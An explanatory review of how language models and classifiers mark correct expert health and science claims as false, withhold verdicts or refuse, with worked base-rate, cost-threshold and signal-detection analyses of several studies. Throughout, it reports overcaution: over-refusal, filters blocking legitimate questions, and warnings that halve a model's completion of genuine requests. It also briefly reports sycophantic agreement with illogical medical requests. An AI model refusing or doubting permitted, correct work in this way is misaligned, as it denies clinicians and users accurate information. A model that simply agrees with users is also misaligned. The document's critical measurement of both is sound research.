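# When AI Systems Treat Correct Expert Claims as Misinformation: Evidence, Costs and Measurement

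## What it means to flag a correct expert claim

Many people now take medical and scientific questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies and researchers also use these models, and simpler programs called classifiers, to check facts and to screen what people ask or post. These systems let false statements through, and they also sometimes mark accurate statements as false, decline to agree with them or refuse to discuss them. When the accurate statement comes from a doctor or a biologist, a safeguard meant to stop misinformation hinders correct expert information.

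On 29 March 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) published new treatment guidelines for chronic hepatitis B. For patients with a raised level of ALT, a liver enzyme, the WHO lowered the threshold for treatment from 20,000 to 2,000 international units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood. A 36-year-old man with 3,000 units and raised ALT therefore qualified only under the new rule. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* (Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of OpenAI's GPT-4, run within days of the change, on this invented patient and four others. GPT-4 mostly gave the old advice, from 2015, and the seven physicians who graded its answers found, on average, 51% consistent with the new guidelines. When the researchers attached the new guidelines, the figure rose to 91%.

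Suppose a liver specialist had told the chatbot that week that the WHO recommends treating this man. The specialist would be right, but a model relying on the 2015 threshold would answer that the specialist was wrong. This exchange is hypothetical, because Siepmann and colleagues asked for advice and did not submit a clinician's statement, but it is only a small extrapolation from their result.

### Four outcomes for the same statement

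One possible response to the specialist's claim is a *false verdict*, in which the system calls the claim false, misleading or unsupported. Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) recorded one in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* when they asked OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model, whether the antihistamine chlorphenamine can relieve allergy symptoms in children as young as one month. The model answered "False" and added that the evidence did not support the claim. Three pharmacists judged the claim true, as did GPT-4o, which cited the British National Formulary for Children.

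A *withheld verdict* is an answer such as "unsure" or "not enough evidence" to a claim that the evidence settles. (Where the evidence is open, the same answer is correct.) Systems differ greatly in how often they withhold a verdict. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions about revised guidelines, with "I don't know" as an option. GPT-5 chose the outdated recommendation about 15% of the time and "I don't know" 2.5% of the time. The older GPT-4o chose the outdated recommendation 8% of the time and "I don't know" 37% of the time. Counting only outdated answers would make GPT-4o look better, although it gave the current recommendation 45% of the time and GPT-5 gave it 71% of the time.

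In a *refusal or block*, the system does not engage with the claim. The model may decline, or a separate filter may stop the request before the model answers. Some services use a fallback, passing the blocked request to a less capable model. Refusing or blocking a legitimate request is over-refusal, and the specialist learns nothing about whether the claim was right.

In a *platform action*, a social network or video site attaches a warning label to a post, removes it or shows it to fewer people. This harms the audience as well as the author, who may not find out that fewer people are seeing the post. Software may pick out the post while a moderator or a written policy determines what happens to it, so a wrong label does not by itself prove that a model misjudged the claim.

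### Rated false, or rated dangerous

An AI system may give a user no answer either because it rates a claim as false or because its developers consider the subject dangerous. In the second case, being correct does not protect the claim. For example, a virologist might correctly describe how a mutation makes a virus spread more easily and ask for help with the next experiment. A filter against biological weapons may still block the request, since correct details would make the material more useful to an attacker.

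Only the falsehood-driven response treats the claim as misinformation. The danger-driven block belongs in the same discussion because it also keeps correct specialist content from someone with a legitimate use for it. The two problems need very different remedies. Attaching the 2024 guidelines corrected most of GPT-4's hepatitis answers, but no guideline will unblock the virologist, because that block comes from a decision about risk. Evidence about one motive is also weak evidence about the other, since a model can be excellent at recognising true statements and still refuse many virology questions.

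### The two-by-two table

For systems that do pass judgement on truth, every verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | Flagged as false, misleading or unsupported | Left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | Wrongful flag | Correct pass |
| **False claim** | Correct flag | Missed falsehood |

*Specificity* is the share of true claims that a checker leaves unflagged, and *sensitivity* is the share of false claims that it flags. A single accuracy figure combines the two. Ryan and colleagues gave OpenBioLLM-70B ten true claims and ten false ones, and it disagreed with the pharmacists once, when it flagged a true claim about chlorphenamine. Its accuracy was therefore 95%, with 100% sensitivity and 90% specificity, though ten true claims are far too few to estimate a rate. In actual use, the share of a checker's flags that are wrong also depends on the base rate, which is the share of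 false claims among all the claims it checks.

Both columns matter because a system can avoid one error by making more of the other. A checker that flags everything catches every falsehood, but it also flags every true claim. A model that never flags a true claim may just be agreeing with everyone, and agreeableness is a known fault of these systems. *When helpfulness backfires* reports that models produced false medical information in response to plainly illogical requests, even when they had the knowledge to recognize the problem.

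Two papers can report false positive rates that measure opposite errors, because they define "positive" differently. In the review *Generative AI and health misinformation*, Nan (2026) uses "false positive" for a true claim labelled false, so "positive" means "flagged". Ryan and colleagues mention a "true positive rate", and their wording implies that a "positive" is a claim judged true. On that convention, the chlorphenamine mistake is a false *negative*.

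Some cases do not fit the table. A system that refuses to answer because a claim seems dangerous has not judged whether the claim is true. The table also has no cell for a withheld verdict, so researchers have to decide how to score it. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts "uncertain" as a failure to match the correct label and also reports it separately, so readers can see how much of the failure is abstention. Partly true claims are harder to score. As Nan points out, much health misinformation attaches a misleading causal conclusion to correct facts, and a flag on such a claim may be right about the conclusion but look wrong about the facts.

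### When a claim counts as accurate

To call a flag wrongful, researchers need a way of knowing that the claim was right. The source they take as correct is the *reference standard*, and a single expert's word is a poor one. Ai and colleagues built a test set from five expert-curated databases. Its refuted claims include planets and nuclear states that qualified researchers reported in print but that later work found not to exist. The team labeled a claim about gene regulation as supported only if at least five papers agreed on the direction of the effect. Expert-sounding language is even weaker evidence that a claim is correct. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes how false claims gain credibility from medical vocabulary and plausible clinical reasoning.

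Asking many experts helps, but common practice can differ from written guidelines, and the choice of standard can greatly change how accurate a chatbot appears. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested three chatbots on thyroid cases. Their answers matched the endocrinologists' most common choice at most 25% of the time, but matched the option closest to the guidelines up to 83% of the time.

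Systematic reviews, which gather and appraise all the studies on a question, are a stronger basis, but they change too. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected reviews from Cochrane, the best-known organisation producing them. Of 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, 512 had received a different verdict. Most often, new evidence had settled a question that an earlier review left open. Sometimes the later review was less certain. For example, a 2014 review strongly backed probiotics to prevent a dangerous bowel disease in premature babies, but the 2023 version called for more large trials.

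Current guidelines turn such evidence into advice. The bodies that issue them have the authority to do so, but experts can still disagree with their decisions. OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) reported that the US drug regulator would drop its boxed warning from more than 20 products. Some doctors supported the change, while others thought the process behind it was flawed. A doctor can correctly say that the regulator announced the change, but needs studies to support the separate claim that the drugs are safer than the old label implied.

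Test answers go out of date as well. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, trained a small model on current cancer guidelines. Its accuracy rose from 44.8% to 58.4% on lung cancer cases whose answers follow current standards. On an older test whose lung cancer answers are largely obsolete, its accuracy fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, but some of the answers counted as errors were correct.

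A reasonable rule is to call a claim accurate if the best evidence available at the time supports it, such as an up-to-date review, a current guideline or a documented consensus. If a claim had little support when it was assessed and later evidence confirms it, "not enough evidence" was still the right answer at the time, though "false" was probably too strong.

### How the systems reach a verdict

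Without a search tool, a language model answers questions about a claim using patterns it learned while being trained to predict text. Training favours older findings, which have had longer to spread. Vladika and colleagues searched the training text of OLMo 2, an open model, for the titles of the Cochrane reviews in their collection and found that earlier reviews were mentioned more often than recent ones. The *training cutoff*, after which the training data holds little or nothing, is therefore only part of the problem. Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff.

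Outdated evidence does not explain every mistake. Meta's Llama 3.3 returned "refuted" when asked whether routine malaria drugs benefit people with sickle cell disease in regions with malaria. That verdict matched neither the 2019 Cochrane review, which supports giving the drugs, nor the 2006 version, which had found very little direct evidence either way.

A classifier placed in front of a model has the narrower job of separating acceptable messages from unacceptable ones. Its developers collect examples of both and train a program, often a small language model, to tell them apart. The program scores each new message, and the system blocks any message that scores above a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold blocks more bad requests but also more good ones. Such a filter usually works from the text alone, with no access to evidence or the writer's identity, so a toxicologist's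 question can get much the same score as a poisoner's.

Retrieval-based fact-checkers consult evidence. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) describes a small system that starts with a claim and a source document. One program ranks the document's sentences by how close they are in meaning to the claim and how many words they share with it, then keeps the top five. A second program decides whether those sentences support the claim, contradict it or provide too little evidence.

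Each step can introduce wrongful flags. In tuning tests, for 94% of claims, the five sentences included at least one that human annotators had marked as evidence. For the other 6%, the program that judges the claim received none of the sentences the annotators had marked.

The formula behind a verdict can also cause a claim to be labeled contradicted when there is almost no evidence against it. One of the tested programs judges each sentence separately and gives three probabilities: support, contradiction and neutral. It weights the support and contradiction probabilities by each sentence's relevance and adds them up to get totals *S* for support and *C* for contradiction. It then computes *C* / (*S* + *C*) and answers "contradict" if the result is at least 0.52. The formula leaves out the neutral probabilities because otherwise four irrelevant sentences could outweigh one that settles the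 question. But if all five sentences are irrelevant, each with 97% neutral, 2% contradiction and 1% support, the formula gives 0.02 / 0.03, or 0.67, and the program answers "contradict".

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also tried a cautious rule. The system gave a firm verdict only when this program and a language model agreed, and otherwise answered "not enough evidence". They expected the rule to reduce mistakes, but it increased them. For Qwen3, the best language model they tested, a combined score across the three labels fell from 0.79 to 0.74. When the two disagreed, the rule often replaced the language model's correct verdict with "not enough evidence", so this kind of caution leads a system to withhold verdicts on settled claims.

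Searching more widely does not always help. Ai and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 406 claims from molecular biology. When they gave it one abstract that experts had chosen as a reference, its verdicts matched the curators' labels 60.3% of the time. With five abstracts from a simple search, agreement dropped to 52.2%. In both set-ups, the model answered "refute" too often because it treated a failure to find support as evidence against the claim. This particularly affects specialists, whose correct statements may rest on a handful of papers that a quick search misses.

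The documents a chatbot relies on may also be out of date. A rheumatology chatbot tied to uploaded guidelines, described in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, told users that no drug in the JAK inhibitor class was specifically approved for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of spinal arthritis, although regulators had already approved some. The chatbot followed its sources faithfully, and so would have confidently contradicted a rheumatologist who knew of the approvals. Models can also fail to apply documents that are current. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that even the strongest of 14 models recognised 98% of the guideline revisions it was shown but fully applied only 78%.

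### Who pays for the error

The most direct harm is to the person who needed help. The man with hepatitis goes untreated for longer, or the virologist gets no answer. Readers are harmed if a warning on a true statement makes them believe it less. People may also lose trust in the checker, the platform that runs it or the experts it contradicts. Experts may stop posting about their subject or give up a tool that keeps refusing them. Nan names suppressed health information and eroded trust as consequences of false positives, but measures neither. These harms need different methods of measurement, since a count of refusals does not measure what readers believe. Withdrawal by experts is particularly easy to miss, because a doctor who has stopped posting leaves no new posts to flag.

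## Why accurate checkers still flag many true claims

Suppose a social network runs an automated checker over 10,000 health posts, of which 2%, or 200, are false. The checker has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so it flags 190 of the 200 false posts and 490 of the 9,800 true ones. Only 28% of its 680 flags are correct. The checker is working as specified, but true posts outnumber false ones by 49 to 1, so a 5% error rate on true posts produces more flags than a 95% detection rate on false ones.

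If the same checker reviews 10,000 posts by specialists and only 0.2% of them are false, it flags 19 of the 20 false posts and 499 of the 9,980 true ones. More than 96% of the posts it flags are therefore true.

A flag multiplies the odds that a claim is false by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. This raises the odds from 1:49 to 19:49 in the first stream and from 1:499 to 19:499 in the specialists' stream. For half the flags on specialists' claims to be right, the multiplier would have to be 499, which requires a specificity of 99.8% at the same sensitivity.

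Overall accuracy does not show what share of the checker's flags are wrong. The checker is 95% accurate in both streams, but a program that never flagged anything would score 98% on the first and 99.8% on the second. A test set with equal numbers of true and false claims would not show the problem either, because 95% of the same checker's flags on it would be right.

### Adjusting a score to the stream

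Many checkers estimate the probability that a claim is false before giving a verdict, and that estimate depends on the mix of true and false claims in the training data. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to correct it when the mix changes. The correction divides the checker's odds by the odds of a false claim in the training data, then multiplies by the odds in the new stream. If a checker trained on equal numbers of true and false claims gives a post a 90% chance of being false, and 2% of posts in the new stream are false, the corrected probability is about 16%. In the specialists' stream, it is under 2%.

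The proof assumes that only the mix of true and false claims has changed, so true claims in the new stream look the same to the checker as true claims in the old one. Specialists' claims may well violate that assumption.

An operator could instead tell a language model how common false claims are and hope that it adjusts. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tried something similar with six open models on a different task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. He told the models that 20% of the texts came from an AI, then that 80% did, and compared the shift in their answers with that of an ideal observer. The raw models' answers shifted only 6% to 51% as far as the ideal observer's. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, five of the six shifted too far, by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. Results may differ for fact-checking,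 but an operator who knows the base rate would be safer calculating the adjustment outside the model.

### What each mistake costs

Even a perfectly corrected probability does not settle whether to flag. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, C_w the cost of a wrongful flag and C_m the cost of a missed falsehood, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Flagging the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_w, because the flag does harm only if the claim is true. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_m. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

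(1 − p) × C_w < p × C_m,

which rearranges to

p > C_w / (C_w + C_m).

If a wrongful flag and a miss are equally bad, the threshold for flagging a claim is an estimated probability of 0.5 that it is false. If a wrongful flag is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4 / 5, or 0.8, and the checker should not flag a claim with an estimated 75% probability of being false.

When a miss would be catastrophic, the threshold for blocking should be lower. Operators of filters against biological weapons might count one miss as 999 times as bad as one wrongful block. The filter should then block any request with more than a 0.001 probability of being dangerous, including one that is 99.8% likely to be innocent. In Elkan's more familiar example, a bank can sensibly decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate. These wrongful blocks result from how the operator weighed the two errors,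 and a more accurate filter would reduce them only by identifying innocent requests with greater certainty.

The same reasoning applies to the checker in the opening example. Acting on its flags avoids 190 misses but means accepting 490 wrongful flags, so it is worth running only if a miss is more than 490 / 190, or about 2.6, times as harmful as a wrongful flag. For the specialists' posts, a miss would have to be more than 499 / 19, or about 26, times as harmful. An operator could reasonably use the checker on the general stream and switch it off for the specialists.

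Developers can give a checker a third option, withholding a verdict. Suppose the penalty is 4 for a wrongful flag, 1 for a miss, and 0.5 for answering "not enough evidence", whether or not the claim is true. The checker should then flag a claim when the probability that it is false is above 0.875, let it pass when that probability is below 0.5, and withhold a verdict in between. If the developer treats withholding as nearly harmless, that middle range widens, and the system will decline to confirm many claims that the evidence supports.

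All these thresholds assume that the probabilities are accurate, so that about 80% of claims scored at 0.8 are false, but often they aren't. Elkan notes that one common type of classifier ranks cases well but gives probabilities far too close to 0 or 1, and suggests finding a threshold by experiment.

### Who decides how bad a mistake is

Philosophers of science argued over the same choice long before automated fact-checking. They call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want far more certainty before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a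 toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of doing science.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting hypotheses would require such judgements, and proposed that scientists instead state a probability and let other people act on it. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The evidence that it is safe might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not for inoculating children. In that case the vet and the paediatrician need different verdicts, but they can use the same probability.

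Rudner had anticipated this view and argued that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his own view. He also conceded that his account did not resemble ordinary science, since textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws with no probability attached.

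Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found a different weakness in Jeffrey's proposal. Scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats dosed with dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Experts re-examined the same slides of liver tissue in 1980 and 1990, and each time counted a different number of tumours. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not readily agree and resorted to majority votes. Calling every borderline growth harmless raises few false alarms but misses some cancers, so regulators may set too lax a limit. Pathologists who call them all malignant protect the public better but may burden industry needlessly. A probability calculated from those counts reflects the pathologists' choices, and the person who receives it cannot remove them.

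Douglas also thinks scientists cannot hand off responsibility so easily, because people treat scientists' claims as authoritative. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele concedes that critics rightly faulted Rudner's original argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

For a chatbot, Jeffrey's advice seems mostly right. A clinician and a worried parent asking about the same drug face different risks, and "probably false, but the evidence is thin" is more useful to both than "false". A filter, however, must either block a message or let it through. Douglas's objection applies to both systems. If the people who label training examples mark doubtful claims as false to be safe, their caution will affect every probability the system later gives, and the operator who sets the threshold may not know about it.

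### Is it worse to believe a falsehood or to doubt a truth?

Choosing values for C_w and C_m means taking a side in a dispute about how much misinformation matters. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) argue in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* that misinformation makes up so little of what people see that reducing belief in it can barely improve how well informed they are overall. They simulated an information score that rises when people accept reliable information and falls when they accept misinformation. Raising trust in reliable sources improved the score far more than reducing belief in misinformation did.

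The stream of 10,000 posts shows why. Suppose a reader gains one point for each true post she believes and loses one for each false post she believes. If she believes 30% of the 200 false posts, persuading her to reject them all gains 60 points. Believing another 0.6% of the 9,800 true posts would gain her about as much. On this scoring, a checker that makes readers even slightly more doubtful of true posts in general could cancel out all its gains on false ones.

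Critics can object to the scoring because it treats every belief as equally important. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that misinformation can harm individuals and societies, including through health behaviour. If believing one false post does 49 times as much harm as believing one true post does good, then a one-point change in belief matters equally for false and true posts. That ratio could be too low for a fake cancer cure, but it is far too high for a wrong date in a post about the history of penicillin.

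Doubting true claims can also do great harm. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) compares rejecting the evidence that COVID-19 vaccines work with believing that 5G masts cause the disease. The first leads people to refuse vaccination, and the second has led people to vandalise masts. Experts still disagree about how widespread false information is and how much it affects people, so Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024) brought together Mercier and the psychologist Sander van der Linden.

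Acerbi and colleagues' argument is persuasive for the average post, and their critics' is persuasive for a few dangerous ones. A checker with a single threshold for "health misinformation" can't act on both arguments, but it could if it used a low threshold for flagging claims that could kill someone and a high one for everything else.

### Being warier without being more discerning

A new version of a checker may catch more falsehoods because it is better at telling true claims from false ones, or simply because it flags more claims of all kinds, true and false. Researchers can distinguish these two explanations using *signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study perception and judgement.

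Imagine that the checker gives every claim a suspicion score. The scores of true claims form a bell curve, and those of false claims form a second bell curve further up the scale. The two overlap. The checker flags whatever scores above a cut-off. Let H be the share of false claims it flags (its sensitivity) and F the share of true claims it flags (1 − specificity). The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. Then

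d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The *sensitivity index* d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and it measures how well the checker distinguishes true claims from false ones. Despite its name, it is not the same as sensitivity. The *criterion* c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means the checker is biased towards flagging claims, though the sign is reversed in papers that count a true claim as the "signal".

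The original checker, with H = 0.95 and F = 0.05, has a d′ of 3.29 and a c of 0. In the table, d′ stays at 3.29 and only the cut-off changes. The table uses the stream in which 2% of posts are false.

| Criterion c | False posts flagged (of 200) | True posts flagged (of 9,800) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.68 | 198 | 1,643 | 11% |
| 0 | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| +0.68 | 166 | 98 | 63% |
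| +1.18 | 136 | 23 | 86% |

Moving from the second row to the first catches eight more false posts but flags 1,153 more true ones. A company could truthfully announce this change as a rise in sensitivity from 95% to 99%. The bottom row makes the fewest mistakes, 87 instead of 500, and is the best setting if missing a false post and flagging a true one are equally harmful. But it lets through nearly a third of the false posts, which few companies would want to defend in public.

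The formulas assume that both bell curves are equally wide, which may not be true of real scores. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham avoid this assumption by using ROC analysis, which plots H against F across many cut-offs. Either approach is better than plain accuracy. *GeoContext* (2026), a test of how well AI models check claims about locations, rejects accuracy as a measure because a model that always answers "no" would get every false location right without being able to tell places apart.

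The same problem appears in research on human judgement. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games meant to teach people to spot misinformation. When the true and false items were comparable, players became more likely to call any news item false, whether or not it was, and no better at telling the two apart. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos of this kind do improve discrimination. Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that this reply came from proponents of the approach analysing their own experiments. Their larger sample still counts for a lot, but the dispute is unresolved.

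Warnings can have the same effect on language models. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave five models false notices, such as bogus payment requests, and matching genuine ones, to test whether the models would carry out the instructions. A simple warning about misinformation cut the share of false notices that Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the share of genuine requests the model completed from 89% to 48%. An operator who looked only at the false notices would have judged the warning a success. Declining an instruction is different from calling it false, but if declining counts as a flag, d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.4 and c moved from +0.34 to −0.76. On these figures, the model became much warier but no better at telling false notices from genuine ones.

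Better instructions can also improve discernment. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), one briefing lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average belief rating for true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 without lowering its rating for false ones. A fuller briefing more than doubled the gap between the two ratings, from 0.88 to 1.96 points. Telling these briefings apart required testing them on both true and false claims.

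### Why specialists' claims may fare worse

The calculations so far use the same 5% flagging rate for true claims no matter who makes them, but there are reasons to expect a higher rate when specialists make them.

Many of experts' claims are new, and training text contains more about older findings. Many are also technical, so the training text includes few similar statements that could help a model recognise them as true. A search may turn up no support for a claim that rests on two or three papers, and Ai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to treat missing support as refutation. Experts also often speak up because a common belief is wrong, and a model trained on thousands of repetitions of that belief may treat the correction as suspect. Vocabulary can also make a true claim look false, because an immunologist describing a real but rare side effect of a vaccine uses many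 of the same words as someone inventing one.

In signal detection terms, specialists' true claims would score higher for suspicion, closer to the false ones. If the true claims' scores are one standard deviation higher and the cut-off stays the same, the checker flags 26% of them instead of 5%. In the specialists' stream, that means about 2,590 wrongful flags and 19 correct ones.

This is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. Specialists tend to write precisely and cite sources, which makes their claims easier to check, and a model may trust professional language. *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026), a test on financial claims, found that models did worse on true statements than on false ones and tended to answer "false", especially the smaller models. But when the test attached true statements to different kinds of speaker, the models did slightly better with professionals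 than with company owners, and worst with ordinary investors. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, though results from finance may not apply to medicine.

Finding out why a checker flags specialists' true claims requires testing it on both true and false claims, from specialists and from everyday life. If it flags specialist claims more often than everyday ones, whether they are true or false, it is biased against technical material, and a higher threshold for flagging such material would help. If it flags more of the true specialist claims but no more of the false ones, it is worse at telling true from false in technical material. Raising the threshold would then clear more true claims only by letting more false ones through, so the checker would need better evidence, such as a current guideline.

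## Claim-checking tests on true statements

Researchers often test models on a mixture of true and false claims and report a single accuracy figure, so readers usually have to calculate the results for true claims from the underlying counts. In some tests a model accepted every true claim, while in others it rejected or failed to confirm a third or more. Much of this variation seems to come from what the researchers asked and which answers they allowed.

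### Supported claims that models would not confirm

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tested their small fact-checking system on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, each paired with one source text. The source supported 858 of the claims, contradicted 152 and did not settle the other 1,025. For each claim, a language model read the five sentences that the retrieval step had selected and answered "support", "contradict" or "not enough evidence". It was instructed to use only those sentences, so "not enough evidence" could be the correct answer even for a claim that the model could have identified as true from its training.

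The models gave these answers to the 858 supported claims:

| Model | "Support" | "Not enough evidence" | "Contradict" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 34% | about 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 24% | about 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | about 13% | about 5% |

(The approximate figures follow from the precision and recall in the paper.)

Qwen3 withheld a verdict on 289 supported claims and Llama 3.1 on 206. Both had an overall accuracy of 81% despite this difference. They did not often call a supported claim contradicted, so counting only false verdicts would make both look safe for experts.

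Mistral confirmed the most supported claims, but it also most often endorsed claims that the evidence did not support. It answered "support" for 57 of the 152 contradicted claims and 179 of the unsettled ones, compared with two and 35 for Qwen3. An operator who chose Qwen3 over Mistral would therefore get fewer wrong endorsements, but also fewer confirmations of supported claims.

Some of the withheld verdicts were reasonable, because the retrieval step sometimes missed the decisive sentence. The 6% miss rate in tuning tests is far too low to explain Qwen3's 34%, but those tests did not include the clinical claims that make up most of the supported set. All three models are also small, and larger ones would probably confirm more claims. The researchers also ran Qwen3 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

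The older kind of program in the study, which judges one sentence at a time, produced many more outright wrongful flags. It labelled 697 of the clinical claims "contradict", although that was not the correct label for any of them. Of these, 531 were unsettled claims. The other 166 were claims that the source supported, so the program wrongly flagged 30% of the 562 supported clinical claims.

### Why a second opinion made things worse

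The team's cautious rule was to label a claim "not enough evidence" whenever this program and the language model disagreed. When the language model was Qwen3, the two agreed on only 31% of claims, largely because the program rarely withheld a verdict, doing so for just 5% of the unsettled claims.

Most of the disagreements were harmless, because the language model had already answered "not enough evidence" and the rule did not change that answer. The rule did harm when the model had given a firm verdict, overturning 133 correct verdicts from Qwen3 and correcting 11 wrong ones. The share of supported claims that the system confirmed fell from 63% to 49%. The remaining "support" verdicts were no more reliable, with 94% correct both before and after the rule was applied.

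A second checker's disagreement is useful only if it tends to occur when the first checker is wrong. This one disagreed with Qwen3 most of the time. Its agreement was more informative, since 91% of the verdicts the two shared were correct. A better design might treat a verdict as more certain when the two agree, and keep the language model's answer when they differ.

### True-or-false tests of health claims

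Ryan and colleagues asked models to answer "True" or "False" to their 20 clinical claims, which left no option to withhold a verdict. GPT-4o got all 20 right, and OpenBioLLM-70B got 19, with its one mistake on the chlorphenamine claim.

Most of the claims concerned what a drug treats, who should avoid it and what side effects it has, so a pharmacist could easily look them up. One true claim, for example, was that mercaptopurine is indicated for keeping Crohn's disease in remission. The test included no claims like a specialist's report of a result that only three papers describe.

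In another part of the study, the models rated some advice too favorably. GPT-4o had advised an imaginary woman who was taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can harm a fetus, and who thought she might be pregnant. The pharmacists split its advice into 16 claims and rated 13 true and three only "mostly true". Both models split the same advice into 13 claims and rated them all true. The pharmacists objected that the advice understated the importance of folic acid and was inconsistent about when to stop the drug.

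In a much larger test, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave four models 2,708 Chinese health claims from Tencent's fact-checking site (*Identification of Online Health Information Using Large Pretrained Language Models*). ChatGPT-4 was the most accurate, at 87%. But that figure reveals little, because 2,028 of the claims were false and only 680 were true. A program that answered "false" every time would have scored 75%.

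ChatGPT-4 gave 327 wrong verdicts, but its accuracy figure doesn't show how many were on true claims. It could have flagged anywhere from none of the true claims, if every error was on a false claim, to 48% of them, if every error was on a true one. For ChatGPT-3.5, which gave 481 wrong verdicts, the upper limit is 71%.

The prompt may have pushed the models towards answering "false", because they were asked whether each item was a rumour and the one worked example was a false claim that soda causes leukaemia. But the models also accepted some popular beliefs that the experts rejected. For example, all four agreed that the water left over from washing rice can be used for beauty.

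Tan and colleagues suggest that the models rejected true claims because they lacked specialised biomedical knowledge or missed the context. This fits the idea that models wrongly reject specialists' claims more often than everyday ones, but the study did not compare the two directly. The experts' label is also debatable for some items. For example, whether rice water "can be used for beauty" depends on what a person hopes it will do.

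### Cancer posts and the trouble with hard cases

Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, tested 21 models on real Reddit posts, which are messier than single-sentence claims. The posts came from communities about breast, lung, colon and prostate cancer. Two cancer specialists labelled them and an experienced oncologist settled their disagreements. The rates in the paper correspond to 156 posts with misinformation and 234 that either had none or were unclear to the experts.

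GPT-4o caught 153 of the 156 but also flagged 40 of the 234, for a specificity of 83%. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash did almost the same, with 39 wrongful flags. On the bell-curve measures from the previous section, GPT-4o had a d′ of about 3.0, which means it was good at telling the two kinds of post apart, and a c of about −0.56, which means it leaned towards flagging.

The team then tried flagging a post only if both models flagged it. This had little effect because the two models mostly made the same mistakes. Wrongful flags fell to 37, and the pair caught one fewer piece of misinformation than either model did alone.

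A newer model did not help much either. With two labelled examples of each kind in its prompt, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, caught 96% of the misinformation and wrongly flagged 15% of the other posts (a specificity of 85%). The small GPT-4.1-nano also caught 96%, but it flagged more than half of the other posts, a difference that would be missed by comparing only how much misinformation each model caught.

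GPT-4o flagged 2,933 of the 133,813 posts in the full collection. Even if every flag was wrong, it left about 98% of innocent posts unflagged, so its specificity across the collection was well above 83%. Because misinformation is rare on the forum, a specificity of 83% would have meant more than 20,000 wrong flags.

The researchers' choice of test posts explains this result. To get enough misinformation for the experts to label, they took 200 posts that four other models had all flagged and 200 that none of them had. The experts found misinformation in only 161 of the 400, so at least 39 of the unanimous flags were wrong or doubtful, and the test counted those posts as free of misinformation. Since four models had already flagged these posts, it is unsurprising that a fifth often did too.

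Specificity therefore depends on both the checker and the claims it is tested on. The 98% is the better estimate for ordinary posts in these communities, while the 83% may be better for posts that look like misinformation but aren't, such as a doctor's explanation of why a popular alternative treatment doesn't work.

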